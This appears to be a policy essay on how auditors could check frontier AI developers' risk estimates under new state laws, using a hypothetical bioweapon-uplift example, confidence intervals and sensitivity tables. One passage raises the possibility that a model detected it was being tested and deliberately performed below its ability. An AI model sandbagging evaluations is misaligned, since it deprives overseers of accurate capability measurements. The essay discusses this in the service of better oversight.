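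New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois goes further than the other two states. Developers there must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

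In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030. The date was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties.

According to the law firm Akerman, Illinois' auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A developer could pass this check with a poor estimate. If its protocol told staff to assume, without evidence, that there would be five attempted attacks a year, the developer would comply by assuming five.

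### What can an auditor reproduce from "low"?

Developers mostly publish verdicts on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Under the policy, the developer should make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues note that the policy does not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed either threshold.

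In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the testing document released with the model, Anthropic stated that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. It added that, under a face-value reading of the wording, many models already gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic considered this reading too literal and expected to revise the wording. An auditor who applied the published threshold as written could therefore conclude that the model had crossed it.

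Some of these verdicts rest on measurements. Anthropic set a twofold improvement as a warning level before its uplift trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anterola and colleagues note that the published ratios come from small samples and have no confidence intervals. So an auditor can't tell from the card whether the true figure was well below two or well above it. Anthropic later judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. That may be due to chance, or the model may have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

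OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biological capability as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model met its threshold. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't estimate the harm that remains once they are in place.

Suppose the developer in the bioterrorism example rates its model's residual risk as "low". An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the tests it listed, rerun any that are available to outsiders, and check that staff followed the developer's framework. The auditor could not recompute the rating, because one reader might take "low" to mean a successful attack every 200 years and another, every 10,000 years. At 100,000 deaths per attack, these are 500 and 10 expected deaths a year.

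### Fixing the claim

The auditor must first replace "low" with a statement that could turn out to be false. In the example, suppose the regulator's limit on added harm is 500 deaths a year. The developer could claim that this version of the model, with its present safeguards, adds fewer than 500 expected deaths a year through attempts by people with little scientific training to start an epidemic. The developer's own estimate is 250.

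The statement is more specific than "low". It refers to added harm rather than total harm, and to the average rather than the median. It covers one named threat, not all misuse, and no longer applies once the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

The auditor and developer also have to agree on how to measure each quantity. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. They fix the amount of computing the model may use, because models succeed more often with more computing, and a model that fails ten times out of ten might succeed if allowed more.

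To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But one success is always enough to put it above zero. In ten runs, one success gives a lower end of 0.25 percent. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent would therefore trigger the rule about 10 percent of the time in ten runs and 63 percent of the time in 100. Requiring the lower end to exceed 2 percent would work better. In ten runs, two successes would then trigger the rule, with a lower end of 2.5 percent, but one would not.

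### Tracing and rerunning

Next, the auditor asks where each number came from, because a total that matches an outside estimate may have been made to match. Anterola and colleagues divide worldwide cybercrime into ten routes of attack, each with a number of attempts, a chance of success and a cost. The ten routes add up to $500 billion a year, the same as the outside estimate they use. They acknowledge that they chose the values to reach that total, so the match is not evidence that any of the values is right.

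The auditor then reruns the calculation with his own code. In the example, he should get 500 deaths a year in total, 250 of them added by the model. If the developer had copied the misprinted equation in the paper by Clymer and colleagues, the rerun would reveal the mistake, because the model would appear to save 1,500 lives a year.

Rerunning the tests is less clear-cut, because AI models don't behave the same way every time. The UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in three of ten runs, and later reported six of ten. Two sets of ten runs would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, even if the model and the test had stayed the same. Before rerunning a test, the auditor should decide how large a difference from the original result would count as a failure to reproduce it.

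### Finding the inputs that decide the result

The auditor now runs a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time. The range for attempts comes from the analyst who was 90 percent sure that the average was between one and 12. Righetti estimated the range for patient attackers, those who persist for six months, from past plots and a survey. The other ranges are invented.

| Input | Developer's figure | Plausible range | Added deaths a year |
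|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 | 1 to 12 | 50 to 600 |
| Share of attackers who are patient | 10% | 7% to 40% | 175 to 1,000 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 100,000 | 30,000 to 300,000 | 75 to 750 |
| Patient attacker's chance of success without AI | 0.5% | 0.2% to 0.8% | 400 to 100 |
| Patient attacker's chance with the safeguarded model | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 150 to 350 |
| Extra attempts that the model encourages | 0 | 0 to 2 | 250 to 450 |

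A change in the number of attempts, the share of patient attackers or the deaths per attack could by itself push the estimate over the limit of 500. The developer's safeguard tests help to measure a different input, the chance of success with the safeguarded model, which could not do so by itself. An auditor who only repeated those tests would therefore miss the three inputs that could.

Changes to two inputs can also break the limit together when neither would alone. For example, if patient attackers had only a 0.2 percent chance of success without AI, and the model encouraged two extra attempts a year, it would add 600 deaths. Six inputs make 15 pairs to check, and ten make 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models are built on the assumption that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified.

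To combine the uncertainties, the auditor could treat the first four ranges as 90 percent intervals of lognormal distributions and assume the inputs are independent. Under these assumptions, the model would add an average of about 470 deaths a year, nearly twice the developer's figure, with about a one-in-four chance that the true number is above 500. The average is higher than the developer's figure partly because the middle of the range for patience is above 10 percent, and partly because lognormal distributions have long upper tails.

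The result therefore depends on what the regulator's limit means. The developer passes narrowly if the average has to be below 500, but fails if the regulator wants to be 95 percent sure that harm is below 500. The auditor can also work out which new evidence would help most. For example, if a study of past plots showed that 10 percent of attackers are patient, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall to about one in nine.

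Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimates show that a conclusion can hold despite large changes in the inputs. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in gross harm if anyone could use it. Moving the worldwide baseline to either end of its range changes this to about $14 billion or $136 billion. If defenders' own AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, it would be $31 billion. All of these are far above the $1 billion that the paper uses as a reference point. But when access is limited to vetted customers, the estimate is below $1 billion with the central baseline and up to about $2 billion near the top of the range. The conclusion that vetted access keeps harm below $1 billion therefore needs better data before anyone relies on it.

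### A new panel and a second team

In the example, two of the three decisive inputs, attempts and patience, depend heavily on expert judgement. The auditor could score the developer's experts on seed questions, as in Cooke's method, or recruit a new panel that hasn't seen the developer's figures. If the new panel thought 20 percent of attackers were patient, the estimate would be 500 added deaths a year, and the claim that the model adds fewer would fail.

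A panel simulated by a language model would be quicker. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the system estimating the risk has much the same architecture as the one being assessed. The auditor could use another company's model, but two models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

A second team would build its own model from the claim alone. The teams would have to agree on outputs to compare, such as the chance that an untrained person succeeds within six months, because models with different structures may have few numbers in common. Seven teams that assessed one ammonia plant got very different results, so the auditor should expect some disagreement too.

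The second team is most likely to help by finding something the first one missed. Suppose it notices the small organised group that attempts an attack once every ten years. If the model raises this group's chance of success from 4 to 5 percent, it adds another 100 expected deaths a year. The developer's claim might still be true, because it covered only untrained individuals. But the regulator would learn that the claim left out a substantial part of the harm.

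### How long an audit lasts

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They also propose thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, along with reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of the fastest changes.

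In the example, the finding would lapse if the developer released a more capable model, weakened a safeguard, or detected seven or more attempts in a year. If attempts average five a year and monitors catch 60 percent of them, the chance of detecting seven or more in a year is only about 3 percent.

An annual audit like the one in Illinois would be too slow without such triggers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April. An audit finished in December 2025 would not have covered the last three of these models.

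### What gets in the way

An auditor needs data that companies rarely publish. Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public access would give them. To test whether a company has achieved this, an auditor would have to know:

- how often its identity checks accept impostors;
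- how often harmful requests get past its monitors and refusals;
- how often criminals take over legitimate accounts or buy access through intermediaries;
- how well it protects the model's weights.

The target is uncertain. The 1.5 percent could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 percent, depending on where the worldwide baseline falls within its range.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, an auditor might not discover that a developer had run a test several times and reported the most favourable result. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting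 confidential material by, for example, letting a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises.

Secret threat information is a different problem because the developer may not have it either. Police and intelligence agencies know about plots that neither the developer nor a private auditor has heard of. Workshop participants quoted by Jackson and colleagues favoured sharing the general structure of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Someone who saw only the structure could notice a missing route of attack but could not check the total. In the example, the number of attempts is one of the decisive inputs and the one most likely to be secret. A government agency could check that number and tell the auditor only whether it lies between one and 12.

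There are also few people who could do this work. Jackson and colleagues report that experts who understand both AI and a particular kind of attack are rare. SaferAI built the nine cyber models and, according to Anterola and colleagues, leads the risk modelling in a consortium studying chemical and biological risks for the EU AI Act. Two of its staff also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but a regulator looking for an independent second team might find that most of the qualified people had helped develop the first team's method.

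Finally, companies are likely to pay their own auditors, since Illinois requires each developer to retain one. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of auditors as a subject for research. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also propose a body to accredit and discipline auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States. It seems wise to create such a body before the first Illinois audits, because companies and auditors will be slow to give up habits that suit them both.

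### What should a regulator do with the number?

Some researchers want a numerical threshold that triggers consequences. Jackson and colleagues summarise an earlier proposal, which three of them helped to write, to calculate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit. Crossing that limit could lead to a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. The main advantage is that a regulator could compare two companies, or public release with restricted access, on the same scale.

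Events in April 2026 illustrate the problem this would solve. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten runs, and OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's framework required none because the company had dropped its cyber category. Anthropic could still add safeguards voluntarily, but an auditor who checked only whether each company had followed its own rules would have passed both.

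The case against a binding threshold is strongest for biological weapons, because there is almost no record of attacks to use in correcting a wrong estimate. A binding limit also gives developers a reason to choose inputs that lower their estimates, as banks could when they modelled their own capital requirements. In the example, a developer could lower its average from about 470 to about 240 deaths just by persuading the auditor that exactly 10 percent of attackers are patient.

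Anterola and colleagues would use expected harm to inform decisions but not to determine them. In their cyber proposal, the trigger is a successful run of the simulated attack, which an outsider can check. The dollar estimates explain why that event matters, but revising them would not change the trigger. This division is sensible, but if no decision depends on an estimate, nobody has much reason to audit it, and a company can cite it only when it is favourable.

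The American state laws mostly regulate procedures. A regulator could also set standards for the safeguards themselves, for example by requiring that no more than one tester in 20 gets past them. Auditors can verify compliance with either kind of rule, but they can't verify an estimate of deaths. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, which is a reason not to write one method of estimating harm into law. But nobody can say how strong a safeguard should be without some idea of the harm it prevents. In the example, the safeguards let one attacker in seven through and the model added 250 deaths a year. If there were 50 attempts a year instead of five, the same safeguards would get the same test results, but the model would add 2,500 deaths a year.

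A regulator can base a decision on an estimate that is far enough from the limit. In the example, the four uncertain inputs give a 90 percent range of about 30 to 1,700 added deaths a year. A limit of 500 falls inside that range, so the regulator would do better to require stronger safeguards or better evidence about patience than to rely on the estimate. If the limit were 5,000, the chance of exceeding it would be less than 1 percent, and the estimate would be good enough to decide. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, the estimate is also good enough to decide on public access to a model like Mythos Preview, because every version of it is far above their reference point.

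A law could also require developers to publish the estimate, its range and its inputs without setting a limit on it. Auditors would then have a specific estimate to test, and companies would have less to gain by manipulating it. SB 53 already protects statements that developers make reasonably and in good faith, so a company should face little risk under that law if it publishes an honest estimate and later has to correct it.
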